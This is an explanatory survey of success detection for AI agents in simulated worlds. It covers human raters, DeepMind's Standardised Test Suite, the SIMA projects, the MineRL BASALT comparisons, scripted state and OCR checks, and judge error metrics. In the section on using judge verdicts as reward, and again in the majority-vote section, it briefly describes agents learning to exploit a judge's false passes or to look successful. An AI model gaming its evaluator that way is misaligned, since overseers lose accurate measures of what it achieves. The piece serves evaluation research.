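# Automated Success Detection for Open-Ended Instructions in Simulated Worlds

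## What a success detector does and why open-ended instructions need one

A success detector takes an instruction and a record of an agent's behaviour, and judges whether the agent carried out the instruction. The agent is a program acting in a simulated three-dimensional world. It receives images like those a player sees on a screen, and sends back movements, mouse clicks or key presses. The detector, or judge, may be a person watching a video, a short script that reads the simulator's memory, or a neural network. Researchers need judges because most of what people ask agents to do in these worlds has no built-in score.

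Game-playing programs mostly did not have this problem, because games like Go and StarCraft end with a winner. A program can play against itself and learn from its wins and losses. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, notes that it is unclear how to apply this method to a world where one participant gives instructions, the other follows them, and there is no reward.

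### Setters, solvers and three test beds

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group had pairs of people share a simulated room. One person, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around, and typed their own instruction. The other, the solver, tried to carry it out. Each exchange lasted at most two minutes. The recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt is called an episode, or trajectory. From 24 basic prompts with up to ten modifiers (a request to refer to objects by colour, for instance), the setters produced 320,144 distinct utterances over 610,608 episodes. In later work, an agent usually takes the solver's place.

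Writing 320,144 scoring rules is impractical, and many of them would be hard to write even one at a time. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you". A scoring function for that request has to handle all the ways of phrasing and fulfilling it, ignore the colour of the cup, and decide what counts as near. Sometimes the wording leaves unclear which object the setter meant. In one of the 2020 episodes, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard it found there. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* counts the episode as a success, which seems right given the wording, though a judge who knew what the setter presumably meant would have failed it.

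Most of the research on judging such instructions uses one of three kinds of world. One is the Playhouse, which the 2020 study called the Playroom, a simulated house with furniture and movable toys and household objects. DeepMind built it for research, so experimenters can read its ground-truth state, the simulator's record of objects and events. Even so, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports that no programmed function can score the range of things people ask for there in a robust or general way.

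DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent) project faced the same problem in commercial video games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja et al., 2024) describes an agent that sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal state. A user may tell it to "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", which the game may not record as a goal. The project uses on-screen text to determine the outcome of some tasks, but relies on human raters for many others.

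Minecraft, the third test bed, is a block-building game with no fixed storyline and no set quantity to maximise. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Minecraft benchmark with 1,581 tasks that a program can check from ground-truth state and 1,560 "creative" tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", that have no simple success criterion. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) gave contestants four Minecraft tasks described in plain English, with no reward function, and had people judge the results.

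### The judge as a function

A success detector is a function D(τ, g) of a trajectory τ and an instruction g. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Other detectors return a score. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge for robot videos that takes the instruction and ten frames of the attempt and outputs a probability of success. The judge in *SIMA 2* (2025), the report on SIMA's successor agent, is a version of Google's Gemini model. It rates each video from 0 to 100 using a written scoring rubric, and 50 or more counts as success. A threshold turns any such score into a pass or a fail, and the choice of threshold determines whether the judge more often passes failed attempts or fails successful ones.

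The Standardised Test Suite, a set of recorded Playhouse scenarios that DeepMind uses to rank agents, includes the instruction "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". To judge whether an agent has succeeded, D must first identify which of several candles the instruction refers to, which requires working out "right of", a relation that depends on the viewpoint. D must also check that the agent used the pillow and not some other object. (The grammar also allows a reading in which the pillow merely lies beside the yellow candle, but people discard it at once.) Finally, D must determine whether the pillow touched the candle, which is difficult because a pillow passing in front of a candle can look much the same in a flat image.

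*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* shows one agent attempt that succeeded and one that failed. In the first, the agent picked up the pillow in front of the table and touched the correct candle with it. In the second, it picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion. The failed attempt also involved a candle touching a soft furnishing, so a judge that only checked for the main words of the instruction might well pass it.

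Success may be especially hard to detect when it depends on contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen automated judges on 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen sources. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, none scored above 0.60, on a scale where guessing earns 0.50. The visual evidence for fitting a peg into a hole is similar in kind to that for touching a candle with a pillow, though the tasks differ.

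### End states and behaviour over time

Some instructions, such as "insert the gear", describe how the world should be when the agent has finished. The agent has succeeded if the gear is in place at the end and was not at the start. Other instructions, such as "walk around the table", describe what the agent should do along the way. An agent that walks once around the table and returns to its starting point may produce the same final frame as an agent that never moved, in which case no judge can tell the two apart from that frame alone.

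In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained a vision-language model, a network that takes images or video together with text, to judge clips of about seven seconds. They then combined the clip verdicts into a verdict on the episode, using different rules for different tasks. For a robot arm that inserts and removes gears, an episode passes if the model judges the first clip a failure and the last a success. This excludes episodes where the gear was already in place at the start or where the arm knocked it out again. For the Playhouse, an episode passes if any one of its clips passes.

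The any-clip rule suits the behaviour being judged, but it gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of the clips in which nothing succeeded. If its errors are independent, an episode of ten such clips passes with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The errors probably aren't independent, since whatever misleads the judge in one clip is often still in view in the next, but more clips still raise the chance of a false pass.

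The candle instruction concerns behaviour. Contact may last half a second, after which the agent can drop the pillow and wander off. Du and colleagues kept one frame per second, eight to a clip, so a touch that short can fall between two frames. Sampling frames can also lose the order of events. *EvOrderBench* (2026) tests models on frames from real videos of people handling objects, including inputs whose frames do not establish which of two actions came first. The correct response to those inputs is to withhold an answer, but only two of the open-model configurations did so on more than 70% of them. When at least one of the actions was visible, most open models gave an order anyway.

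Whether an instruction concerns only an end state can also depend on the scoring rules. Abi Raad and colleagues told their human judges to fail any episode in which the agent did irrelevant things first, even if it completed the task afterwards. Under that rule, checking the agent's inventory is not enough to score "collect wood", because the agent's earlier actions also matter.

### Counting a judge's errors

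Evaluating a success detector requires episodes whose true outcomes are known, usually from human raters or ground-truth state. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 10.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Real failures | 18 | 72 | 90 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge passes, here 8/10 or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes, here 18/90 or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (8 + 72)/100 or 80%.

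A judge that marks every episode as a failure without looking at it would be right about all 90 failures and wrong about the 10 successes. Its plain accuracy would be 90%, higher than that of the judge in the table. Data this imbalanced are common. When *SIMA 2* tested Gemini models as agents in its worlds without training them on gameplay, the smaller model succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger on 7.0%. A judge that always answered "fail" would have been right at least 93% of the time.

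Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on real successes and the accuracy on real failures:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

The judge in the table has a balanced accuracy of (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 80%. The judge that always gives the same verdict gets (0 + 1)/2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss. Du et al. and Navasardyan et al. report balanced accuracy for this reason.

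Balanced accuracy can also hide low precision, which is the share of passes that are real successes. The judge in the table has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but 18 of the 26 episodes it passed were failures, so its precision is 8/26, or about 31%. When successes are rare, even a modest FPR can produce more false passes than true ones. Balanced accuracy also depends heavily on the test data. Chen reports 95.2% for RoboJev on new episodes from a single model of robot, while the best judge in *FailBench* averaged 77% across its sources. The judges differ too, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone, but a balanced accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the test set.

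### Ranking, filtering and reward

Experimenters use a success detector's verdicts in three main ways. They rank agents by the share of episodes that pass. They filter data by training an agent to imitate only the trajectories that pass, a method known as filtered behavioural cloning. They also use the verdict as the agent's reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. In robotics, a "fail" can also trigger a second try. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), early work with vision-language models mainly trained them to recognise finished tasks, and researchers later used their verdicts in reinforcement learning.

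Ranking tolerates a good deal of error. If an agent's true success rate is s, the judge will report a pass rate of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × s

With the rates from the table, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 26% of the time, and one that succeeds 30% of the time appears to succeed 38% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the better agent still ranks higher. This ranking holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both agents. If the weaker agent failed in ways that the judge passes half the time, it would appear to succeed 53% of the time and would rank higher. Even then, the error affects only a table of results, and someone can correct it by rescoring the recordings.

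When the detector filters episodes, its errors end up in the training data. Of the 26 episodes it passed, 18 are failures, and the agent will imitate them as readily as the successes. Filtering still raises the share of successes from 10% to 31%, and because the dataset is fixed before training begins, nothing the agent learns from it can add new errors to it.

Using the judge's scores as reward removes that limit, because the agent being trained keeps producing the episodes that the judge scores. Suppose all 18 false passes come from one habit, carrying the yellow candle to a cushion. In a hundred attempts, the agent is rewarded 18 times for the habit and only 8 times for real success. Training strengthens both, the habit probably more, so the next hundred attempts contain more of it. The FPR of 20% described the old agent's failures. As the habit replaces other failures, the FPR rises towards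 100%, and the pass rate that the experimenter sees rises too.

Missed successes also do harm, because they slow learning. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calculates that an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success needs about a thousand attempts before an evaluator has anything to reward. A judge that misses half of all successes doubles that number. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), on training robot policies, therefore recommends high precision first, and then a TPR high enough for the agent to learn. Du and colleagues wanted the effects of both kinds of error understood before anyone used their detector as a reward model, a learned judge whose output serves as the training signal.

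A stricter threshold is a simple way to reduce false passes. *VLAW* (2026), another robotics project, found that its judge was too lenient when asked for a plain yes or no. The project instead passed an attempt only when the judge assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false passes before any policy learned from them. A higher threshold can also reject real successes, which matters more when the agent rarely succeeds.

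## Human raters: live scoring, recorded video and the errors people make

Researchers check most automated success detectors against human raters. These raters also make mistakes, and the way experimenters collect their verdicts affects which ones.

### Live evaluation in the Playhouse

The most direct way to judge an agent is to have a person interact with it live in the Playhouse. The person plays the setter, thinks up instructions and questions, and judges how the agent responds. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* calls this interactive evaluation and treats it as a gold standard, because DeepMind ultimately wants agents that can cooperate with people in real time. An episode lasts five minutes and contains 3.5 instructions on average. Each agent plays about 2,200 episodes, or about 7,700 instructions, which takes more than 180 hours of human time.

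Besides being expensive, live scoring makes agents hard to compare. Setters choose their own instructions, so no two agents face the same test. Scores also vary between participants and between sessions with the same participant.

People also tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which can distort comparisons. In a hypothetical example, a strong agent succeeds on 80% of easy instructions and 50% of hard ones, and a weak agent succeeds on 60% and 20%. If both receive equal numbers of easy and hard instructions, they score 65% and 40%. If three quarters of the weak agent's instructions are easy while the strong agent's mix stays the same, the weak agent scores 50%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. The same habit can hide progress over time, since setters who notice that an agent has improved may start giving it harder instructions.

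Live evaluation also rules out slow agents. Many of DeepMind's agents ran at about half the speed that real-time play requires, and the largest, with 165 million parameters, was too slow to evaluate live.

### The Standardised Test Suite, step by step

DeepMind built the Standardised Test Suite (STS) to avoid these problems. It replaces the live setter with recordings of earlier human play and moves the judging to afterwards. The procedure for an instruction like "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow" is as follows.

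1. Researchers mine a scenario. They search recordings of two people playing together for an exchange worth testing, using only recordings that the agents never trained on.
2. The simulator replays the context. The agent receives the observations that the human solver received, but the recorded human actions override its own, so it arrives at the test with the same history behind it.
3. At a takeover point, the replay stops and the agent gains control. This may be the moment when the setter finished giving the instruction, or a later one, such as when the human solver approached the right shelf.
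4. The agent acts for a fixed length of time, and the simulator records the result, which DeepMind calls a continuation.
5. A human annotator watches the video, skipping through it freely, and places a single marker at the first moment of success or failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the annotator marks a failure.

An agent's score is the share of its continuations that annotators mark as successes. The original suite has 16 task categories, such as lifting objects, arranging them and answering yes/no questions. Each category has ten scenarios, which the researchers picked from a month of recordings to span a range of difficulty. They included some easy ones because weak agents can't be compared if they all fail every scenario. Agents choose their actions partly at random, so each agent attempts every scenario ten times, for a total of 16 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 continuations per agent.

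Rating recorded continuations takes less than a sixth of the human hours of live evaluation, because annotators can skip through a video and don't have to invent instructions or wait for the agent to act. If live evaluation needs about 183 hours per agent, the suite needs about 30 at most, or a little over a minute for each continuation. With 25% fewer annotators, DeepMind could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month. It had used the suite to evaluate more than 500 agents by the time it published the method.

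After the takeover point, the recorded setter's avatar stands still and can't respond to what the agent does. The suite therefore can't test tasks that need the setter's help, such as a conversation or handing over an object. The method also requires restoring the simulator to the exact state it was in when the human was playing. DeepMind could do this in the Playhouse with considerable engineering work, but commercial games rarely allow it.

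### Agreement with live evaluation

A cheaper test is useful only if it ranks agents in much the same order as the expensive one. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank agents identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| STS score | 0.81 |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 |
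| Action log-probabilities | 0.46 |

Scripted probes are tasks for which researchers wrote both the instruction and a program to score attempts. Action log-probabilities measure how much probability the agent assigns to the actions people took in recordings it has not seen, so the agent never attempts a task. They are quick to compute, but they give every action equal weight. In the candle task, a human solver is idle for many frames and grasps the pillow once. An agent that predicts all the idle frames but misses the grasp gets a good log-probability and never picks up the pillow. The measure helped identify very poor agents, but the better ones had similar scores near the top of its range.

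The order of the three measures is plausible, but the correlations are less certain than they look. The p-values published with 0.64 and 0.46 fit a sample of about 19 agents. If the STS comparison used a similar number, its true correlation could be between about 0.55 and 0.9. The agents were also all variants of one design, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), so the suite may rank agents less reliably when they fail in unrelated ways. People supply the verdicts in both the STS and live evaluation, so a mistake they make in both settings would not lower the correlation.

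One MIA variant had no visual input but still did reasonably well on the question-answering scenarios. Many questions had only a few possible answers, and the agent could learn from its training data which ones were common. It failed almost completely on scenarios that required action, where guessing is little use. The annotators were right to mark its correct guesses as correct, but a judge that sees only the answer cannot tell whether the agent looked or guessed. DeepMind left the design of a score that penalises guessing to future work.

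### What annotators get wrong

To monitor its annotators, DeepMind randomly inserts reference episodes with known outcomes into their work. Annotators reach close to 90% balanced accuracy on these episodes. The paper concludes that rating errors add little variance to the results. This is right for random errors, which largely average out over 1,600 continuations, but averaging does not remove systematic errors.

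The researchers also had people attempt the STS scenarios, and participants of average skill scored only about 73%. To find out why, the researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures. The player was at fault in 59 of them, and the other 41 were due to problems with the annotation.

| Source | Cause | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | No attempt | 25 | The player did not try the task |
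| Player | Imprecision | 19 | Poor control or inattention, such as an object that fell off a stack |
| Player | Out of time | 13 | The player did not finish before the deadline |
| Player | Control problems | 2 | The player could not move the avatar |
| Annotator | Rigidity | 15 | The annotator applied the criteria very strictly |
| Annotator | Ambiguity | 15 | The right verdict was unclear |
| Annotator | Mistake | 11 | The annotator marked a success as a failure |

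Only the 11 mistakes were plain slips. The rigid annotators had reasons for failing players, such as an unnecessary chat message or a row of potted plants in which some lay on their sides. The ambiguous cases mostly involved colour, particularly shades of pink and off-white, or the number of objects in a room when one was hard to see. These cases may have no correct verdict, and a different annotator might well have passed the same video.

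These figures are fairly consistent. If 27% of average players' attempts are marked as failures and 41% of those failures are due to annotation, then annotation accounts for about 11 of the 27 percentage points. Counting all of those attempts as real successes, which is generous because some were ambiguous, raises the players' success rate to about 84%. The annotators would then have missed roughly 13% of real successes, which is close to the error rate on the reference episodes.

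However, the team reviewed only failures, so the table gives no estimate of how often annotators pass attempts that failed. The only indirect evidence is that expert players reportedly score close to 100% on the suite, though the paper doesn't show the data. They couldn't do that if annotators failed one real success in ten at random. Annotators may miss successes mainly on clumsy or borderline attempts, which experts seldom produce. Or they may pass nearly every real success and err mostly by passing failures, in which case a balanced accuracy of 90% would mean that they pass about one failure in five. It would be useful to know which explanation is right, because false passes do the most damage when verdicts serve as a reward.

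### Expert judges in commercial games

In the SIMA project, Abi Raad and colleagues could not use the STS method because commercial games are hard to return to an exact earlier state. Their agents start from saved games instead, and human judges watch recordings of the agents. The team built its task list from common English verbs and from verbs that came up when people played the games or tried out the agents. The tasks range from "turn left" to "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing".

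Judging the second of those takes some knowledge of No Man's Sky, so the project requires judges to have played the game they are judging for at least 16 hours. Many did so over several weeks. Several judges, typically five, rate each video independently, and they apply the project's strict rule against the agent doing irrelevant things first.

To learn what a good score would be under these conditions, the team had experienced players attempt a set of No Man's Sky tasks. The same judges rated the recordings in the same way and weren't told that they were watching people, though they may sometimes have guessed, since people and agents tend to move differently. The players succeeded on 60% of the tasks, the SIMA agent on 34%, and an agent trained without any language input on 11%.

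The human score is low partly because of the strict rule. One player, told to "recharge the mining beam", opened the starship menu first. Another, told to "mine oxygen", switched into analysis mode after scanning. A casual observer would probably have passed both players if they then did what was asked. Abi Raad and colleagues add that even a perfect player might not reach 100%, because judges disagree about the more ambiguous tasks.

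An agent's success rate therefore means little without a human score from the same judges on the same tasks. The SIMA agent's 34% in No Man's Sky looks poor against a ceiling of 100%, but much better against the 60% that human players scored. The STS uses different tasks and judging rules, so experts' near-perfect scores there don't show that No Man's Sky players are less skilled.

The agent without language serves a similar purpose to the MIA variant without vision. It satisfied about 11% of instructions without receiving them, presumably by doing whatever players usually do in that situation. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can "cut the carrot" without having read the request. To limit this, Abi Raad and colleagues tried to choose settings that allow several different actions, ideally with more than one instruction tested from the same starting point.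 The 11% is a rough measure of how often it still happens.

*SIMA 2* still uses people to rate videos of tasks that no program can score, in six commercial games. Each video still receives five independent ratings because raters do not always agree. The project also kept the comparison with experienced players, but scored them both with and without the agents' time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and players lost time to inattention at the start, streaming delays and fiddly controls. The scores without a limit give a better idea of what is achievable, but they are not a like-for-like comparison with the agent.

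### What a majority vote can fix

The simplest way to combine five ratings is to go with the majority. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

- all five right: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.328
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.073

These add up to about 0.991, so five raters who each misjudge one video in ten would, as a group, misjudge fewer than one in a hundred.

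The calculation assumes that raters' errors on the same video are independent. This is reasonable for slips, such as clicking the wrong button or looking away at the wrong moment, but not for most of the annotation problems in the STS review. Of those 41 problems, 15 were ambiguous cases and another 15 came from strict readings of the criteria. If one rater misjudges a cushion that is somewhere between pink and off-white, the other four are more likely to misjudge it too, because they see the same ambiguous color.

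Suppose instead that raters are always right on 80% of videos and that the other 20% are so ambiguous that each rater guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. Each rater is still right 90% of the time (80% plus half of 20%). But the majority of five guesses is also right half the time, so the group is right 90% of the time too, and adding more raters would not help. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a misleading camera angle leaves each rater with only a 40% chance of being right on a video, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

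Real raters probably fall between these two cases, since their errors include both individual slips and shared confusions. Five ratings should therefore be more accurate than one, but by less than the increase from 90% to 99.1%.

Collecting five ratings per video also helps identify ambiguous videos. In the coin-toss example, at least one rater disagrees with the majority on about 94% of the ambiguous videos, while all five agree on the clear ones. An experimenter who keeps the individual votes can set the split videos aside or rewrite the instructions that produced them. This does not catch errors that all five raters make. If a candle hides the gap between the pillow and its target, they may all report a touch that never happened, and an agent that had learned to look successful could fool all of them in the same way.

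### Choosing the better of two attempts

A pass-or-fail verdict is also a poor fit for tasks that agents almost never complete, or that they complete more or less well. The four Minecraft tasks in the 2021 and 2022 MineRL BASALT competitions were examples. Agents had to find a cave without digging down to it, build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen two animals of the same kind beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village without harming the village. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the organisers deliberately left out reward functions. A sister competition, MineRL Diamond, supplied one for every task.

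*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from the second competition, compares agents with one another instead of scoring each alone. The paper explains that it is hard to say what score half an animal pen deserves, or whether two raters would mean the same thing by that score. A rater who cannot score half a pen can usually still tell that it is better than no pen.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers compared agents. They recorded each agent in a set of test worlds. A human contractor then watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and decided which had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these results into scores. Like the Elo ratings used in chess, TrueSkill gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak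 one, but it also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so new agents' ratings move quickly and established ones slowly. The organisers needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking settled.

To combine the four tasks, they converted each TrueSkill score x into

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' scores on that task. Dividing by σ alone would have put the tasks on an equal footing, but it would also have blown up tiny differences on any task where all the agents performed alike. Setting a minimum of 1 prevents that. It mattered for the house-building task, on which every entry did about equally badly.

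The winning team, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and no more than 0.15 on any other. The second-placed team scored more evenly across tasks and averaged 0.61, against 0.67 for KAIROS. Whether KAIROS had the better agent depends on how much weight the waterfall task deserves, which raters cannot settle by scoring more carefully.

For the second competition, the organisers moved from a small pool of contractors to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%. They also had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and explain each choice in writing. The organisers read the explanations and threw out 417 answers, many because the text was duplicated or irrelevant, which left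 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 workers. About one answer in eight was unusable, even though the workers had near-perfect records, and the organisers would have had trouble spotting these answers without the written explanations.

The share of draws fell from 80% in 2021 to between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The drop was welcome because a draw adds little to a ranking, but the cause is uncertain. The agents had improved, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The organisers point out that the change of raters could also explain the drop, since paid workers on a new platform may have been less willing to answer "draw". Draws were most common for the two hardest tasks, the animal pen and the house, and the organisers collected extra comparisons for both to make the ranking more reliable.

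The final ranking is plausible, because two human experts came far ahead, with average scores of 2.43 and 2.17, and an agent that pressed keys at random came last, with −1.35. The best program, from a team called GoUp, scored 0.73. The comparisons took 273 hours and cost nearly $15,000, or a little under $5 per valid answer.

A comparison doesn't show whether either agent succeeded. One agent wins each match even when both wander about and build nothing, so a score of 0.73 cannot be turned into a success rate. This makes the results hard to use for deciding which episodes to keep as training data. The organisers partly made up for this by asking raters more specific questions about each pair of videos, such as which player had found a cave and which seemed more human-like. The answers show that GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' but chose poor places for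 them and took poor pictures. A judge that checked only for a waterfall would have missed most of the difference between this agent and a person.

The organisers can also use the specific questions to check the raters. A random agent should do badly on nearly all of them, so a good score suggests that something is wrong with the answers. Milani and colleagues make one exception, for the question of which player harmed the village least, because an agent that accomplishes nothing rarely does any damage.

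*SIMA 2* collected both pass-or-fail ratings from people and side-by-side comparisons, in which people chose the more successful of two attempts at the same instruction. The researchers used a small set of the comparisons to adjust the rubric for their Gemini judge until its scores agreed with people's preferences. This agreement shows that the judge tends to score the better attempt higher, but it does not by itself show that 50 out of 100 is the right threshold for success.

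## Scripted checks: simulator state, on-screen text and key presses

A scripted check is a short hand-written program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Unlike a human rater, it always gives the same verdict on the same episode, and it costs almost nothing to run once written. But it can use only information from the simulator, the screen or the agent's key presses, and each new kind of instruction needs a new check. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* notes that researchers can't tell which scripted tasks will agree with human judgement until they have built them. The scripted tasks DeepMind built for the Playhouse had a rank correlation of only 0.64 with live evaluation.

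### Predicates over simulator state

Experimenters have the most information in research worlds, because the simulator records where every object is at each moment. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about that record, such as "the agent is holding a cube more than a metre above the floor". The simplest check tests the predicate at every time step and passes the episode if it becomes true before time runs out.

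For its first Playhouse agents, DeepMind wrote six probe tasks of this kind. In the instructions below, X and Y stand for objects.

| Task | Instruction | The episode passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near the X | the agent comes within 1 m of the X |
| Lift | Lift an X | the agent lifts an X above 1 m without first picking up anything else |
| Position | Put an X near a Y | any X is within 1 m of any Y at any time step |
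| Colour | What colour is the X? | the agent's first answer is on a list of allowed colours |
| Existence | Is there an X in the room? | the agent correctly answers yes or no |
| Count | How many X are there in the room? | the agent gives the right number, from zero to five |

The agent has 30 seconds for Go and two minutes for the others. A check for "lift the cube" could take its height, time limit and rule about wrong objects from DeepMind's Lift task and add a minimum holding time.

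```
MIN_HEIGHT = 1.0     # metres above the floor
MIN_TIME   = 0.5     # seconds
TIME_LIMIT = 120     # seconds

time_held = 0
for each time step until TIME_LIMIT:
    obj = the object in the agent's grip, if any
    if obj exists and obj.type is not "cube":
        return FAIL
    if obj exists and obj.height > MIN_HEIGHT:
        time_held = time_held + length of time step
    else:
        time_held = 0
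    if time_held >= MIN_TIME:
        return PASS
return FAIL
```

Each constant settles something the instruction leaves open. If the cube starts on a shelf 1.2 metres up, the agent can pass the check by gripping it for half a second without raising it. Measuring height from the cube's starting position would fix that, but the programmer would still have to choose a distance. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* raises the question of whether the required height should depend on the object.

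The minimum holding time is no easier to choose. Without one, an agent passes if it jerks the cube upwards for a single time step and drops it. If the minimum is five seconds, an agent fails when it lifts the cube and promptly puts it back, even though most people would accept that as a success.

The check also accepts any cube. Suppose the room contains a red cube and a blue one, and the setter has just been talking about the red one. A person would understand "the cube" to mean the red one, but the check would also accept the blue one. The programmer can avoid this by placing only one cube in the room or by specifying the intended cube in the check. Both fixes are easy when a script creates the room and the instruction together, but they don't work for an instruction that a person has just typed.

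DeepMind also had people play the probe tasks under the same conditions as the agents, with no feedback on whether they had succeeded. They passed 93% of the Lift episodes but only 65% of the Position episodes. Some presumably ran out of time or made mistakes, but DeepMind also found that players' ideas of a finished task did not always match the programmed definition. The word "near" is a likely source of disagreement. If the program measures distance from the middle of a bed, for instance, a ball on the floor beside the bed may be more than a metre away.

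The Position check can also produce false positives. It first confirms that no X is already within a metre of a Y, but then reports success if one is that close for even a single time step. An agent that carries a ball past the bed on its way to the door would pass the check for putting the ball near the bed.

Checking answers to questions raises a related problem, because the programmer has to list the acceptable answers. DeepMind used a similar word list to test whether setters mentioned coloured objects that were really in the room. Human setters scored only 87%, partly because they used colour words missing from the program's dictionary. Nobody could write a complete list of answers to an open question such as "what are you looking at right now".

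Predicates can also describe more complicated events. Abi Raad and colleagues use them in the Playhouse and two other research worlds: WorldLab, which has sensors and doors, and Construction Lab, where agents build things from interlocking blocks. The tasks include attaching a connector point to the top of a large block and chopping carrots with a knife. A check can detect chopping only if developers have built it into the world and the simulator records it.

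Minecraft suits this method well because much of the game consists of acquiring items. MineDojo's programmatic tasks cover survival, harvesting, combat and the "tech tree", in which players make progressively better tools. For a harvesting task, the program can compare the agent's inventory with its starting inventory. This comparison would not show how the agent got the items, which matters if the instruction was to mine them and the agent found them in a chest.

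*SIMA 2* uses 50 of these tasks, each with 15 different starting configurations, to test agents that never trained on Minecraft. SIMA 2 had successes on 26 of the 50, while the original SIMA agent completed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. Those two are also among the most likely to happen by accident, since dirt is everywhere and spiders come to the player. A predicate can't distinguish an agent that understood "harvest dirt" from one that hits whatever is in front of it.

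DeepMind also tried a check that needs no separate predicate for each instruction. The simulator replayed a human setter's instruction to the agent, and a program tested whether the first object the agent lifted was the one the human solver had lifted. This works however the setter phrased the request. But it wrongly fails an agent that lifts a different, equally suitable object, and it doesn't work for tasks that involve no lifting. DeepMind used it only to compare agents and to monitor training.

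### On-screen text, pixels and key presses

A commercial game may hide its internal state, but it often displays text when something happens. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the text in an image into characters that a program can search. Abi Raad and colleagues used it mainly for No Man's Sky and Valheim, which display a lot of text. Their tasks include "mine carbon", "open the exosuit menu" and "cook food". A simple check for "collect wood" in Valheim could be:

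```
AREA   = the part of the screen where pick-up messages appear
WORD   = "wood"
FRAMES = 3

count = 0
for each frame until the time limit:
    text = OCR(crop(frame, AREA))
    if WORD is in lowercase(text):
        count = count + 1
    else:
        count = 0
    if count == FRAMES:
        return PASS
return FAIL
```

A program that searched the whole screen for the word "wood" might pass an agent for opening its inventory or looking at a recipe, because the word can also appear in menus. Requiring three frames in a row protects against a single misreading, but if the software fails to read the middle frame of a brief message, the check misses a real success.

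Because this program looks for the word "wood", it also accepts "fine wood" and "core wood", which are other items in Valheim. Whether it should depends on what the user wanted. Requiring the message to be exactly "wood" would exclude them, but it could also exclude a message that included the quantity.

Even a message read without error shows only that wood entered the inventory. The agent might have dropped a log and picked it up again. This can't happen if the agent starts from a saved game in which it carries no wood, so the check depends on the starting state as well as the program.

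The larger limitation is that OCR can detect only what the game's designers chose to announce on screen. A user might reasonably ask an agent to "see if you can jump over this chasm", but designers have no reason to display a message when the player lands on the other side. Other games in the SIMA collection have much less text than No Man's Sky and Valheim, so OCR covers a very narrow range of behaviour in them.

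*SIMA 2* extends automatic scoring to eight commercial games, partly with functions that examine pixel colours and the agent's actions. The team writes each function by hand for its task. For example, a function might detect that a menu slot has changed to its highlighted colour or that a health bar has become shorter. Checking colours is more reliable for menus and status bars, which keep the same colours and positions, than for objects in the world. A check for a red house could miss the house when it looks brown at dusk, or mistake another red object for it.

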